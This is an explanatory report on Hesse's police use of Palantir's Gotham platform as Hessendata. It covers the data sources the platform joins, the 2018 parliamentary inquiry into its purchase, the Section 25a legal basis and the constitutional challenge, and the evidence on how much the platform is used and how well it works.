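# Hessendata: how the Hesse police bought and used Palantir's Gotham before the constitutional challenge

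## What Hessendata is and what it does with police data

Hessendata is a data analysis platform that the police of Hesse, the German state around Frankfurt and Wiesbaden, have used since 2017. It brings records from several police systems into one program, where officers can search them together and see how people, things and events connect. The software is a version of Gotham, the platform that the US company Palantir Technologies sells to security agencies, adapted to the Hesse police's databases.

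The main dates run as follows:

- May 2016: Peter Beuth, the state's interior minister, leads a delegation to the United States, where Palantir presents its software in Palo Alto.
- 31 May and 14 December 2017: Hesse awards Palantir two contracts, one temporary and one long-term, neither after an open tender.
- June 2018: The state parliament adds Section 25a, a legal basis for automated data analysis, to the Hesse police act. It also sets up a committee of inquiry into the purchase.
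- January 2019: The committee publishes an interim report.
- 2019: Complainants with the backing of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil-liberties organisation that works through the courts, challenge Section 25a before the Federal Constitutional Court.

Several agencies share the work. The State Police Headquarters (Landespolizeipräsidium), part of the Interior Ministry, commands the force, and its head, Udo Münch, ordered the purchase. He first made the State Criminal Police Office (Hessisches Landeskriminalamt), the central agency for detective work, responsible for defining what the police needed and judging whether the software met that need. In April 2017 he moved this job to the Frankfurt police. The police procurement office (Präsidium für Technik, Logistik und Verwaltung) examined the procurement law and formally awarded both contracts. The state data centre (Hessische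 Zentrale für Datenverarbeitung) houses the servers. From the summer of 2017 a steering group under Münch brought these agencies together with the ministry's budget officer. The data protection commissioner, an independent authority, supervises how the police handle personal data.

The software's functions are on record mainly because its purchase became a political dispute. The Hessischer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/3* (2019), the interim report of its committee of inquiry, quotes long passages of testimony from the autumn of 2018. Its account of the software's functions relies on three people: David Frank, a detective and analyst with the North Hesse police who demonstrated the program live to the committee; Bodo Koch, who had led the project at the Frankfurt police; and Laura Rudas, who worked for Palantir.

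None of the three was disinterested. Frank had contributed to the market survey on which the long-term contract rested, and told the committee that he was enthusiastic about the product. The one outside expert, Sachar Paulus of the Mannheim university of applied sciences, was asked whether other suppliers could have done the job, so he did not examine Hessendata itself. The Social Democrats (SPD) on the committee rejected its findings on the purchase but agreed that the police needed software of this kind. The testimony is therefore good evidence of what the program can be made to do on a screen, but weaker evidence of how much it helps. The committee found that police analysis had become considerably faster, but it had no timed comparison, only the demonstration and the accounts of officers who used the software.

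The name hessenDATA appears to have come into use between late 2016 and September 2018, but the committee's findings give neither a date nor a reason for the change of name. Sabine Thurau, president of the State Criminal Police Office, told the committee about a conversation in the autumn of 2016 and referred to the software as hessenDATA, "or at that time still Palantir". The parliament's mandate to the committee, of June 2018, refers only to Gotham. By September 2018, police witnesses were routinely using the new name.

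Other states have also chosen names for the technology that don't mention the supplier. In 2022 Beuth answered written questions about the platform from Felstehausen, a member of the left-wing party Die Linke. In *Nutzung hessenDATA durch Behörden und Dienststellen außerhalb der hessischen Polizei* (Felstehausen, 2022), he noted that North Rhine-Westphalia had introduced the same technology under the name DAR and that Bavaria was developing its version as VeRA. Both names are abbreviations for cross-database research and analysis.

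### The sources it joins

Three of the connected sources are databases that officers fill during ordinary police work. POLAS, the police information system, holds data from the prosecution of offences. CRIME is a preventive database of information that later investigations may need. ComVor is the case-handling system, and Frank told the committee that the police use it for all their proceedings. It therefore has to record everyone who appears in a case, including the person who reports a burglary as well as the person who commits it.

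The remaining sources come from particular investigations. Hessendata takes in traffic data, which show who was in contact with whom and when. These data come from telephone interception and from phone companies, which hand them over under Section 100g of the code of criminal procedure. The platform also takes in forensic extracts, which are the contents specialists read out of a seized phone, including the messages its owner exchanged on messenger services. Another source is police teleprinter messages (*Fernschreiben*), an old name for what is now a formal internal e-mail system. Officers can also import the results of searches in social networks.

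This list describes the platform in October 2018, but exactly what data the platform could draw on is less clear than it seems. Hessischer Landtag documents show that the State Criminal Police Office wrote to the ministry in December 2016 to justify the purchase. In that letter, the office gave a wider range of sources that an investigator has to combine, including physical surveillance, GPS tracking, and information from intelligence services and banks. Frank named none of these as a connected source. But the office also explained that officers write what they learn into the case-handling system, so some of this information can reach Hessendata through ComVor. In his reply to Felstehausen, Beuth referred simply to joining "all police sources".

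The platform does not collect data itself. Rudas stressed that Palantir brings no data of its own and that customers keep control of theirs. The platform also cannot reach the internet, because the police network it runs on has no direct internet connection. A search in a social network has to be done elsewhere, and an officer then loads the result.

Hessendata cannot change the police databases it draws on. Thomas Kaspar, technical director of the state data centre, described a firewall between the platform and the databases, with a few deliberate openings that let the platform read certain data. The firewall would block any attempt to write to them.

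All of this is accurate, but "no new data" refers only to collection, and the objections to the software concern what happens to the data afterwards. Barbara Dembowski, who handled the project at the data protection commissioner's office, told the committee that the platform in part processed almost all police data holdings, alongside everyday police work. Her office had argued early on that this processing needed its own legal basis.

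### The Amri message

Frank's main example of that processing begins with Anis Amri's attack on a Christmas market on Breitscheidplatz in Berlin on 19 December 2016, in which twelve people died. The Federal Criminal Police Office (Bundeskriminalamt) then sent police units across the country a teleprinter message listing all of Amri's known means of communication: 20 phone numbers, by Frank's account, and some Facebook account names. The office asked every unit to check whether it had come across any of them, since a local cell might still exist.

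Under the old method, an officer searched each database separately for each item on the list, typing it in or copying it across. The phone numbers alone required 60 searches across the three main databases. Each analysis unit that received such a request also checked the numbers in its own small local system. According to the December 2016 letter, officers also entered the same information into the case-handling system for the court file, again into a second system so that colleagues could search for it, and often a third time into an analysis program that could draw the connections.

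With Hessendata, the check needs to be done only once for the whole state. Frank was more interested in a function he called tagging. The officer opens the message and marks the word "Amri". The program searches its holdings for that name and shows what it finds. The officer recognises the right man, Anis Amri, who is on the federal list of *Gefährder* (people whom the police think capable of a serious politically motivated attack), and confirms the match. From then on, the message and the person are linked.

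Frank explained that a search for "Anis Amri" would never have found this message, because only the surname appears in it. Tagging turns the name into a database object, with Amri's date of birth and everything else the police have stored about him. An officer who searches for the date of birth will now find the message, even though the date does not appear in it.

Suppose, to extend Frank's example, that one of the 20 numbers also appears in the contact list of a phone seized in a drugs case, and that the phone's owner once reported a stolen bicycle. The phone extract contains the number but not why it matters, the message contains the same number but no mention of the phone, and ComVor contains the owner's name and address in an unrelated file. Joining these records immediately shows that this person had a terrorist's contact details, which no single source shows. The police therefore learn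 something new about a person without collecting any new data.

That is the software's purpose and the root of the legal dispute over it. Police elsewhere describe the effect similarly. A Landtag von Baden-Württemberg paper on that state's 2025 contract for Gotham cites experience in Hesse, Bavaria and North Rhine-Westphalia to show that automated analysis permits inferences, and compares these with what officers can do by hand.

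The inference may be worthless. Contact lists are full of wrong numbers, former flatmates and pizza delivery services, and a link in the database looks the same whether or not it means anything. Tagging adds a source of error, because an officer decides which "Amri" the text refers to. That is simple when the surname is rare and its bearer notorious, but with a common surname, a wrong click would attach the document to the wrong person, and later searches would keep finding it there.

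The example is also limited as evidence because Hesse did not have the software in December 2016. Frank was showing the committee how an old message would look in the new system, not reporting a lead that the system had produced. The police cite an arrest in the town of Eschwege as an actual success.

### Who may see what

Hessendata controls access to each attribute, meaning each piece of information attached to a person. Koch explained this by using himself as a hypothetical offender. Under the older arrangement, the police would have entered Bodo Koch as a thief in one database and as a Salafist in a separate one belonging to the state security branch. Hessendata instead has a single entry for him, which includes his place of birth, address, record of thefts and some secret state security information, and the system determines which of these each police unit may see.

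Koch called this modern data protection and tied it to a Federal Constitutional Court ruling on "hypothetical re-collection", which lets the police use data from an intrusive measure for a new purpose only if the law would allow them to collect it again for that purpose by comparably intrusive means. The police can hardly follow this rule unless their system distinguishes between the individual items in a record.

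Dembowski gave the committee a more independent view. She said the graded access scheme determined who could use the system and with which rights. Anything an officer was not allowed to see in ComVor was also hidden in Hessendata, and the police could put extra protection on particular records. She found the scheme very sophisticated. But in November 2018, nearly a year after the second contract, her office had not yet reached a final assessment or worked through the documents on the current version.

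Attribute-level control determines what an officer sees, but the platform still holds and joins the whole record. None of the witnesses quoted in the Hessischer Landtag report explained what happens when two people are connected through an item that the searching officer cannot see. The program might hide the connection entirely, or it might show that one exists and withhold the reason.

### Where the servers stand

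The State Criminal Police Office at first planned to keep the servers on its own premises. Dembowski told the committee that her office had "massive concerns" about whether this would meet technical data security requirements. After the Frankfurt police took over the project, the servers went into the state data centre instead. The committee treated the move as a result of the objection, and Koch confirmed that the commissioner's criticism was known when his team looked for the safest place in Hesse. Dembowski said she did not know what other reasons had played a part. The new location satisfied her office because the data centre already handled the rest of the police's data processing.

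POLAS, CRIME and ComVor were in the same building, so the project could connect them without sending anything over the internet. The Hessendata machines are separate from the centre's standard servers. Kaspar said that Palantir employees set them up in a side room and then left, and that the employees had no access to any other state server. The committee found that the Hessendata servers belong to Hesse, although witnesses called them "Palantir servers".

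The data centre provides the secure room, power, cooling and network, and runs the machines. The police are responsible for the software on them. Kaspar said his staff could monitor the firewalls with police permission, but could not check what the application itself was doing. The police procurement office was responsible for that.

The police still needed Palantir's employees to fit the platform to their network. The employees worked alongside police project staff, on state laptops that accepted no ordinary USB sticks and could send e-mail only internally. Those who stayed longer went through security vetting, but they could enter the data centre before the vetting was complete. Others came for only hours or days, which was too short for vetting. The police gave this group no access to the servers in the data centre and let them work only with project staff present. When asked whether data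 could still leak, Kaspar said that one cannot rule this out with any software.

According to the government, outside agencies have no access to the live system. In his reply to Felstehausen, Beuth reported one case of more limited access. In 2020, selected users at the Federal Criminal Police Office received temporary access to a closed-off copy of the software, which held a fixed set of data and had no connection to the source databases.

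## The parliamentary inquiry and the press dispute over the purchase

On 20 June 2018, the Hesse parliament set up a committee of inquiry into the purchase at the request of the SPD and the liberal FDP. The governing parties, the Christian Democrats (CDU) and the Greens, abstained, but they held seven of the committee's thirteen seats, so their majority decided the interim report's conclusions.

Parliament asked whether the police had broken procurement law when they bought Gotham and, separately, when they hired tow trucks. It also asked whether the deal with Palantir affected the state's security or secrecy interests, whether the software had a legal basis, which members of the government had taken part, and whether the government had told parliament and the public the truth. In its assessment, the majority did not answer the last question separately, but it found that the files Beuth showed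 to party representatives in June 2018 were complete.

The committee had little time, because the state election fell in October 2018 and the parliament's term was running out. Between July and December it gathered 255 folders on the software, heard 16 witnesses and commissioned one expert opinion. The witnesses included the officers who wrote the market survey, Beuth and, on the last day of hearings, Palantir's Laura Rudas. The committee also collected 633 folders on the tow trucks but did not get to that part of its inquiry.

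All parties agreed to stop taking evidence on 10 December. Eight days later the CDU and Greens voted to adopt the report. The SPD, the FDP and Die Linke voted against it, and each wrote a dissent. The committee lapsed at the end of the parliamentary term. The FDP called for a new inquiry into the towing contracts, but none of the three parties called for one into the software in its dissent.

The majority found no breach of procurement law in either contract. The SPD considered both unlawful. The FDP accepted the temporary contract of May 2017 and rejected the long-term one of December. Die Linke conceded that the temporary contract might have had a legal basis. Unlike the SPD, however, it objected to the software itself.

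### Urgency

Hesse gave Palantir the temporary contract as an urgent award, without competition. The rules allow this if circumstances the authority could not foresee make the need especially urgent, and if the authority did not cause the urgency itself.

The majority concluded that the events of 2016 met this test. Witnesses described the attacks in Würzburg, Ansbach and Berlin, and Koch said the police had been watching suspected cells in Hesse. Andreas Röhrig of the State Police Headquarters said that a single investigation could yield so many phones and computers that officers needed weeks or months to go through them.

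The SPD called the urgency a pretext. Thurau and her deputy at the State Criminal Police Office, Vera Lindenthal-Gold, had both indicated that the need was years old, and an authority that has put off a purchase cannot claim urgency. Lindenthal-Gold's testimony gives this some support, since her office had asked the police technology headquarters at the start of 2016 how it could link its data better. But that was before Beuth's trip to California, so the same testimony weakens the SPD's other argument, that the purchase began with the minister's enthusiasm for Palantir.

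The timeline is also a problem for the majority's position. Police officials and procurement lawyers first discussed an urgent award on 14 November 2016, but Palantir did not receive the contract until 31 May 2017, six and a half months later. Die Linke argued that an ordinary procedure would have caused no appreciable disadvantage. The FDP, which was otherwise critical, described the urgency as undisputed.

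The best case for the award is that a new threat can make an old shortage urgent. The majority showed convincingly that the police needed help soon, but said much less about why they could not have foreseen the need, though the rule also requires that it be unforeseeable. The long delay makes it harder to believe that there was no time to approach a second supplier, although it does not prove that the danger was invented, since public bodies can be slow in a real emergency.

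### Whether anyone else could have supplied it

The long-term contract was a sole-supplier award, which is lawful only when no other company can meet the requirements. Hesse relied on a market survey of October 2017, in which the Frankfurt police compared five suppliers and found that only Palantir met all eight criteria on which the suppliers differed.

Professor Sachar Paulus, the committee's expert, disagreed. He concluded that other companies could have provided comparable solutions on 24 October 2017, the date of the survey, and he named IBM, SAP and SAS. The police had not included SAS in the survey.

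Paulus acknowledged limits to this opinion. He had judged whether the alternatives could have met the specification, not whether they would have met all of it, and he had not estimated the work or cost involved. He did not have the Frankfurt police's survey, and what he knew of the police's particular needs came from some internet research. He had not looked closely at interfaces, where separate programs exchange data. He said the police would have needed a test lasting three to six months to find out whether a rival product worked.

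The majority emphasized these limits. The police wanted a finished product that ordinary detectives could use at once, without the trouble that interfaces often cause. Guido Bormann, the procurement lawyer who advised the police, told the committee that a public buyer did not have to wait for a company to finish its product or rely on its promises. Paulus himself acknowledged that Palantir was ahead, because it had already built many of the analyses that others would have had to develop.

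But he declined to call this a unique position. The majority treated his remark as an admission that only Palantir's software was ready for immediate use, which goes further than he did. It also criticized him for not proving that a rival could do the job. That is a fair criticism of his opinion, but it does not show that no rival could do so.

The evidence on the other side was no stronger. According to the Hessischer Landtag report, the officers based the survey on product descriptions and their own experience with the suppliers' products. Bormann said the law did not oblige them to contact every company. He also said he had accepted the survey's findings because he lacked the technical knowledge to check them. His legal approval is therefore not evidence that the survey was technically reliable. Paulus told the committee that buyers normally collect information from many suppliers and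 then verify it in test installations, because sellers choose what to show in a demonstration.

The FDP objected more specifically that the survey had compared Palantir's complete platform with single components from its competitors. For SAP, the officers had assessed HANA, a database, although the company also sold Investigative Case Management, a package for police investigations. If the FDP was right, SAP's poor result is weak evidence of what the company could have offered. The majority did not address this objection in its findings.

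Much therefore depends on whether Hesse could reasonably insist on a product that was ready immediately. This requirement is easier to accept for the temporary contract than for the long-term one, initially set at five years, because the temporary contract could run for up to twelve months and give the police a working system until about the end of May 2018. Even the longest test that Paulus described would have fitted between the survey and that date, though it would have left little time to award a new contract and change systems.

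The majority also pointed out that no competitor had challenged the contract. After the award, Bormann published a notice in the EU's official journal, which gave companies 30 days to apply for a review. Only Rola, a T-Systems subsidiary, responded. It sent questions to the police procurement office but took no legal action. The lack of a challenge is only modest evidence in Hesse's favour, because a company may have commercial reasons not to sue a police force it hopes to sell to. Bormann would not speculate about motives.

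### Whether the police favoured Palantir

The SPD claimed that the temporary contract had given Palantir an advantage and that the police had then tailored the specification to Palantir's product. The majority rejected both claims. Anna-Lena Heinz, a lawyer at the police procurement office, saw no legal advantage in holding the temporary contract, since the buyer alone decides what it needs. Frank said his superiors had been open to a better product if the survey found one. René Hoffmann, one of the survey's two main authors, called the process absolutely open, and Koch said the officers had given suppliers the benefit of the doubt.

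Heinz answered a legal question, but in practice the demand for immediate readiness clearly favored Palantir, which by October 2017 had held a contract with the Hesse police for almost five months.

The criteria give some grounds for suspicion. There were three that only Palantir met: access control for each attribute, a finished platform with a single user interface, and built-in research in social networks. Frank praised the detailed access control in Hessendata and said that it had "afterwards" become part of the specification. He may have meant only that the police wrote the specification later, but his words also fit the SPD's view that officers saw a feature in Palantir's product and then required it of everyone.

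The demand for social network research is odder, because Frank told the committee in October 2018 that the police did not use the function for fetching data from the internet at all. Koch had also justified the criterion by saying that the software must be able to process social media data however officers obtained it, and Hessendata did that. Even so, ten months after the contract, the police were not using a function that was part of a requirement that had helped to rule out four companies.

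The survey and Bormann's legal memorandum were both dated 24 October 2017, which added to the mistrust, and the SPD found identically worded passages in them. Bormann said that the police had completed the substance of the survey well before then and that he had only removed legal conclusions from their draft. This is plausible, since he had seen the survey in draft.

The FDP counted six versions of the survey and found that the first, of 12 September, already concluded that only Palantir met every requirement. That sentence stayed almost unchanged to the end, while the officers were still revising the specification they were supposed to measure the products against. Hoffmann, however, testified that two or three weeks before the final date they were still asking whether IBM's product was equivalent, in which case they would have had to approach both companies. The officers may have been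 checking a provisional result. Even so, the survey is weak support for an award without competition, because it reached its conclusion before its criteria were final.

### The minister's part

The majority found that Beuth had merely prompted the police to consider such software. He told the committee that he did not care who supplied it. Münch testified that he had ordered the purchase without consulting the minister, and no witness described an instruction to choose Palantir.

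The opposition relied on internal notes. In minutes from November 2016, the State Criminal Police Office recorded that Beuth had told an official to find out what big-data software the office used and what it needed. The SPD read this as an order to buy from Palantir. The words do not amount to such an order, but they do show that the minister ordered a survey of needs after seeing a product he liked.

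According to another note, from March 2017, the ministry wanted a demonstration of the working software for Beuth by early or mid-April. Palantir needed at least twelve weeks after signing a contract, and it had not yet signed one. Münch had testified that the minister set no deadlines. Beuth's office manager, Roland Wagner, said that Beuth had often asked how the purchase was going. Die Linke saw signs of time pressure throughout the files but conceded that the committee had not established whether the pressure came from the ministry.

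The parties also disagreed about why Münch had moved the project from the State Criminal Police Office to the Frankfurt police in April 2017. The majority accepted that the office lacked staff. The SPD replied that the office had planned for ten people and Frankfurt for nine. The FDP added that only three of Frankfurt's nine came from its own force, so Münch could have seconded the other six to the office instead. Lindenthal-Gold said Münch later told her the ministry had found her office unconstructive.

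Staffing therefore seems to explain the move only partly. The SPD's explanation, that the move was meant to secure a quick award to Palantir, is also only partly convincing. The State Criminal Police Office had itself asked for permission to buy the software and was preparing a contract, so the move can explain the speed of the purchase better than the choice of supplier. Thurau also wanted to ensure that any permanent system would suit Polizei 2020, the national programme to unify police computer systems. Münch and the head of the Frankfurt police, Gerhard Bereswill, saw no conflict with the programme, because the platform sits on top of the existing databases and could draw on new ones.

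Wagner's testimony also revealed that Beuth had met Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, for breakfast at the Hotel Oranien in Wiesbaden in June 2017. Wagner and Rudas were there too. The temporary contract was two or three weeks old, and the police had begun preparing the long-term one. Beuth called the meeting a courtesy visit, because Karp had missed the delegation in Palo Alto. Beuth, Wagner and Rudas all said they had not discussed the purchase.

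The majority treated this as established. The FDP found it hard to imagine, and thought the meeting unacceptable even if it was true. The SPD wondered why Beuth had chosen that moment, since Karp came to Europe several times a year. The three matching accounts are some evidence, but all three witnesses had an interest in the answer, the committee did not hear Karp, and Wagner admitted he remembered almost nothing of the conversation. Nothing in the evidence shows that the breakfast influenced the award.

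Members of the SPD, FDP, CDU and Greens had accompanied the minister, Beuth, to Palo Alto, and he recalled that they had all been rather taken with the software. The four the report names later served on the inquiry committee as members or substitutes.

### Price, vetting and data

Parliament had asked what specific harm to the state's security would result if the government published the price. The majority took no further evidence on this. It held that Palantir's trade secrets were sufficient reason to withhold the figure. That may be legally correct, but it does not answer the question about security. The FDP spoke of a procedure worth millions.

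Die Linke did find one related cost, about €300,000 for a program called BitBox, including its operation at the state data centre. BitBox gives officers a protected route to the internet, and in May 2017 officials judged that they needed it to run Palantir's software safely in the police network. Die Linke found no trace of a procurement procedure for it, and no witness could describe one. Paulus was surprised that the platform had needed an extra component.

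The committee did not establish how many Palantir employees had worked for the police. The majority was satisfied with the precautions the police had taken. The FDP did not accept slow security vetting as an excuse for letting unvetted employees into the data centre.

It also quoted a Frankfurt police planning document that provided for six workplaces where Palantir's developers would use their own laptops. This contradicts the testimony that they worked only on state machines. The plan does not prove that they used their own laptops, since the police may have changed it, but the majority's findings do not mention the document.

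On data flows to the United States, the majority concluded that use of the data for anything other than permitted police purposes was "technically and contractually excluded". That is too strong, because the same report acknowledges that no data processing is absolutely secure. Dembowski, of the data protection commissioner's office, was more cautious. She said her office assumed that no data could reach the United States, based on what the police had described, including the use of Palantir's German subsidiary. No witness or dissenting party produced evidence of a leak, but the FDP and Die Linke argued that nobody could rule one out.

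### Palantir's reputation and the public argument

In October 2018 the committee agreed to give Jannis Brühl of the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* the hearing transcripts he had requested. That month Holger Bellino of the CDU complained about newspaper rumours that the government had held back drafts of the market survey, a suspicion the FDP had raised in the committee. The drafts were in the files, and the FDP later based much of its dissent on them.

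Die Linke drew on press reports to argue that Hesse should not work with Palantir at all. It cited early investment in the company by In-Q-Tel, the venture capital firm of the US Central Intelligence Agency, and Palantir's work for the US military. It also cited leaked documents about a sabotage campaign against WikiLeaks that Palantir and two other firms proposed in 2010.

Its most recent example was Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' personal data. The whistleblower Christopher Wylie had said that at least one Palantir employee helped the consultancy. Münch replied that he knew of no solid accusation and that Palantir denied any business relationship with it. The majority noted that the allegations appeared only in March 2018, after both awards. The police therefore could not have overlooked them when the awards were made, but the timing does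 not settle whether Hesse should have reconsidered the contract afterwards. Röhrig said his staff had read the earlier critical press coverage but gave more weight to the Dutch police's good experience with Palantir.

Die Linke's more fundamental objection was that the analysis also includes witnesses and victims. The party feared that a tool bought to fight terrorism would come to be used against everyday crime. Dembowski, who supplied part of the party's argument, said an officer could in theory make all the same connections by hand, but only by thinking of the right questions and working through large stacks of files. She therefore considered the software a new kind of data processing.

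Die Linke also wrote that Europol, the EU's police agency, had decided to stop working with Palantir. The claim came up again when the SPD members Faeser, Eckert and colleagues (2020) questioned the government about the company in *Zusammenarbeit mit Palantir in Hessen*. They said Europol had told members of the parliament's interior committee that Palantir's programs did not meet its security standards. The Interior Ministry countered with a June 2020 statement by the European Commission that Europol was still using the software.

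Campaigners have continued to warn of American access to the data. After the Constitutional Court's 2023 ruling, the Humanistische Union, a civil-liberties group, issued a statement titled *Keine Geschäfte mit Palantir und Peter Thiel!* In it, the group's Franz-Josef Hanke, one of the complainants in the case, argued that nobody could seriously rule out access by Thiel, Palantir's co-founder. He offered no evidence that such access had occurred.

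A plan to use another Palantir product, Foundry, in the pandemic had prompted the questions from Faeser and colleagues. The ministry tried out Foundry in spring 2020 with anonymised data, without testing any rival's software, and dropped the plan when infections fell.

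## Section 25a and the scale of use

Hesse had no legal provision written for Hessendata during the first year the police ran it. The committee's majority nevertheless held that the police act and the code of criminal procedure had been a sufficient basis since December 2016. In its assessment in the Hessischer Landtag report, the majority didn't cite a specific provision in either statute or explain how they covered the platform.

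The argument for this view is that the police already held the data and could search each database by hand, so the software could count as a faster way of doing the same thing. Dembowski's office, however, wanted a special legal basis from early on because of how much police data the platform processed.

### The first year

The police signed the temporary contract in early June 2017 and began connecting their databases to the platform. Bereswill, the head of the Frankfurt police, told the committee that his staff had discussed the legal basis with the Interior Ministry's legal unit. They had also met the commissioner's office several times and, as he remembered it, were always told it had no objections.

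Dembowski described a more grudging arrangement. Her office had let the police test the software with real data, but chose the word "tolerate" so that nobody could mistake this for approval. She called the arrangement borderline, and said that she and her colleagues had debated it repeatedly, including with the commissioner, Michael Ronellenfitsch. They also wanted the police to find out with Palantir whether the platform could produce useful results with less data. They thought the draft minutes were too vague on this point, so they spelled it out in an e-mail.

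Her account is more credible because it reflects poorly on her own office. The two witnesses may not have disagreed much about the facts, though. When a supervisor voices doubts but lets a project continue, the people running it can easily conclude that there is no real objection.

The office gave way partly for technical reasons. Invented records would not have shown what the software could do, and using old, inactive records would have intruded on people's rights just as much. The timing also mattered. Dembowski recalled that her office first heard of the project the day before the attack on Breitscheidplatz, and that it hesitated to take a counterterrorism tool away from the police on what she called formal grounds.

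Even so, "test" understates what the police were doing. Dembowski herself said that a test with real data is ordinary data processing. From 1 January 2018, Hesse also had the software under the long-term contract, still without a special statute. The police were no longer deciding whether to keep the system, though they may still have been working out how to limit it.

While the bill was still under discussion, the police called Dembowski to ask whether they could do certain things in the meantime. She answered that new European data protection rules now applied and that the discussion about a legal basis had lasted more than a year. She said that if the provision did not come soon, she would have to stop the project at some point.

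The SPD concluded that the police had worked with real data without a legal basis until parliament acted. Beuth maintained in his 2022 reply to Felstehausen that the platform had always operated under applicable law. The constitutional complaint of 2019 did not settle the dispute, because it challenged the new statute and not the police's use of the platform in the year before it. But the majority's case is weak, because the majority recorded that Section 25a had removed the office's concerns without explaining why the office had been wrong to have them.

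### What parliament permitted

Parliament adopted Section 25a in June 2018. According to Dembowski, it came in a package of legislation on the domestic intelligence service, not in the main reform of the police act, which passed earlier.

*Verfassungsbeschwerde* (Singelnstein, 2024) compares the original wording with the version that replaced it in 2023. Singelnstein, a law professor in Frankfurt, wrote it as counsel for six people challenging the newer version, so his criticisms are those of an advocate. His description of the old wording is still useful, and Die Linke's dissent, which quotes part of the text, matches it on the permitted purposes.

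Paragraph 1 allowed the police to process stored personal data with an automated analysis application "in justified individual cases", for either of two purposes:

- **Preventive combating of crime.** The offence had to be in the catalogue in Section 100a(2) of the code of criminal procedure, which lists the crimes for which investigators may intercept telecommunications. The catalogue includes murder, but also gang theft and serious forms of fraud.
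- **Averting a danger.** The danger had to threaten the existence or security of the federation or a state, or a person's life, limb or freedom. Danger to valuable property that the public has an interest in preserving also qualified, as did the prospect of equally serious environmental damage.

These purposes have very different thresholds. To avert a danger, the police need what German lawyers call a concrete danger, meaning a particular situation that will probably end in harm soon if nobody intervenes. Preventive work starts before any such situation exists. For this work, the 2018 text required a crime from the catalogue but did not say how much the police had to know about who might commit it, or when. In 2023 parliament added an intermediate threshold, which requires facts suggesting that someone will commit an offence of a recognisable kind within a foreseeable period.

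The main restraint on preventive use was therefore the phrase "justified individual cases". It ruled out running the program over everyone in the databases just to see what turned up. But parliament did not define a justification in Section 25a or require officers to write one down. The phrase also fit poorly with how the platform works, because the police must join the databases, for all cases and for everyone recorded in them, before they can search across them in one case. The 2023 version treats the joining and the analysis as separate steps.

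Under paragraph 2, the police could use the data to establish connections between people, groups, institutions, organisations, objects and things. They could also exclude insignificant information, assign incoming findings to known facts, and evaluate stored data statistically. Frank's work on the Amri message fits this description well. The list began with the words "in particular", so it gave examples and left other methods open.

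Under paragraph 3, introducing such a system or making a major change to it required an order from the head of the police authority or an official appointed by the head. The police had to consult the data protection commissioner first but did not need the commissioner's consent. They had already been using Hessendata for about a year when this rule took effect, so the duty to consult mattered mostly for later changes.

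It is also hard to say which changes are major. The current law still uses the term, and Kurz, Leibfarth and Marx (2026) object to it in *Stellungnahme des Chaos Computer Clubs an das Bundesverfassungsgericht zur automatisierten Datenanalyse*, written on behalf of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association. They point out that a programmer can alter an essential property of software by replacing a few lines of code. They find it unclear who decides whether an update is major, and by what criteria.

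The larger gaps in the 2018 text were that it did not list the kinds of data the police could analyse and did not distinguish between suspects and everyone else. In 2023 parliament added a list of data types and completely excluded data that the police obtain by bugging homes or secretly searching computers.

Opinions on the provision were divided by the time the committee reported. The SPD saw it as the suitable legal basis that had been missing. Dembowski said that it reflected what the software did, and that her office now supervised the project quite differently. Die Linke accepted that the police should fight terrorism efficiently, as long as they did so proportionately, but thought the new law moved them from "friend and helper" towards "Big Brother". The party compared Hessendata to a *Rasterfahndung*, a computerised dragnet search, to which the police could keep adding new data.

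The party also feared that officers would draw wrong conclusions from records taken out of context, and it thought the police were more likely to include some groups in such analysis than others.

### A witness in ComVor

Suppose a woman sees a fight outside a bar in Kassel and gives the police a statement. They record her name, address and phone number in ComVor. A year later, other officers investigate a group they suspect of planning a robbery, and one of its members was in the fight. Could they run an analysis that brought up her name?

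The 2018 text allowed the police to use her data even though nobody suspected her of anything. Robbery is in the catalogue, and the purpose test concerned the crime the police wanted to prevent, not the people whose data they used. The "individual case" would be the investigation of the group. Her details were stored personal data, and paragraph 2 described connections like the one between her and the man.

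The police had foreseen such results. Die Linke found in the files that the police counted even simple contact persons among the people affected. The party also gave examples of the labels the program can attach to a link, including "was a witness in investigation proceedings" and "was the victim of".

Such a label may help the woman, because an officer can see from it why her name has appeared and has a reason to disregard it. If the man has threatened her since the fight, she may want the police to see the connection. But whether the label helps her depends on the officer's judgement. Any legal protection had to come from outside Section 25a, for example from the access rights in ComVor or the constitutional rule on hypothetical re-collection.

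The 2023 wording excludes case-handling data about uninvolved people from the analysis, though Singelnstein considers the exclusion inadequate. According to a June 2025 report by the broadcasters NDR and WDR, which Kurz and colleagues cite, the police kept feeding the same amount of data into the platform after the Constitutional Court's judgment and only restricted what officers could see. If so, data about witnesses may still be in the system even though officers can no longer see it.

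### How often the police use it

The Interior Ministry has given few figures. In his October 2022 reply to Felstehausen, Beuth wrote that the platform supported work against serious, organised and politically motivated crime every day. He did not say how many officers used it, how many searches they ran or which offences the searches concerned. He did say that since May 2017 the police had passed results obtained specifically through Hessendata to authorities outside Hesse in three cases. Two cases concerned politically motivated crime and one concerned serious crime. He withheld further details for tactical reasons.

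The larger numbers come from the report by NDR and WDR journalists, which Kurz and colleagues cite. It gives about 15,000 uses a year, or 60 per working day, and 2,000 police officers as users. That would average seven or eight uses per officer per year.

Kurz and colleagues infer that the police use the software routinely, and not only for the dangers and serious crimes the law was meant for. This does not follow from the number alone, because one terrorism investigation might produce dozens of searches in a day, and a "use" could mean a single query or a whole session. Testing the inference would require a breakdown of the searches by offence and by the legal purpose officers relied on.

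There are other signs that use has spread. The police bought the platform for state security work, and Bereswill told the committee that other fields would perhaps follow. In January 2019 Die Linke wrote that the police were already using it against organised crime. By 2022 Beuth was also citing its use against networks involved in child pornography and the sexual abuse of children. All of this may have been legal, because the catalogue in Section 100a(2) covers many crimes in these fields. The spread may only show how much use the 2018 text allowed.

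### The Eschwege arrest

Both the police and the ministry cite the arrest of a 17-year-old from Eschwege, a town in northern Hesse, as a success. Police officers told the committee that he had been about to carry out an attack. Koch said his team was deeply convinced that it could not have prevented the attack in the same way without the improved analysis.

Beuth said in 2022 that officers had used Hessendata to prepare and evaluate a mixture of unstructured data very quickly. The results strengthened the suspicion that the youth was preparing a serious act of violence against the state, and the police obtained a search warrant and an arrest warrant. In Beuth's words, the police had prevented an Islamist attack.

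On this account, the police already suspected him, and the software helped them support that suspicion quickly enough to get the warrants, rather than picking an unknown attacker out of the databases. That could well have been decisive if he was about to act. But Beuth did not say which connection the program had revealed, how long officers would have needed to find it by hand, or how the prosecution ended. Without that information, the case is good evidence that the police found the software useful, but much weaker evidence that it prevented an attack.

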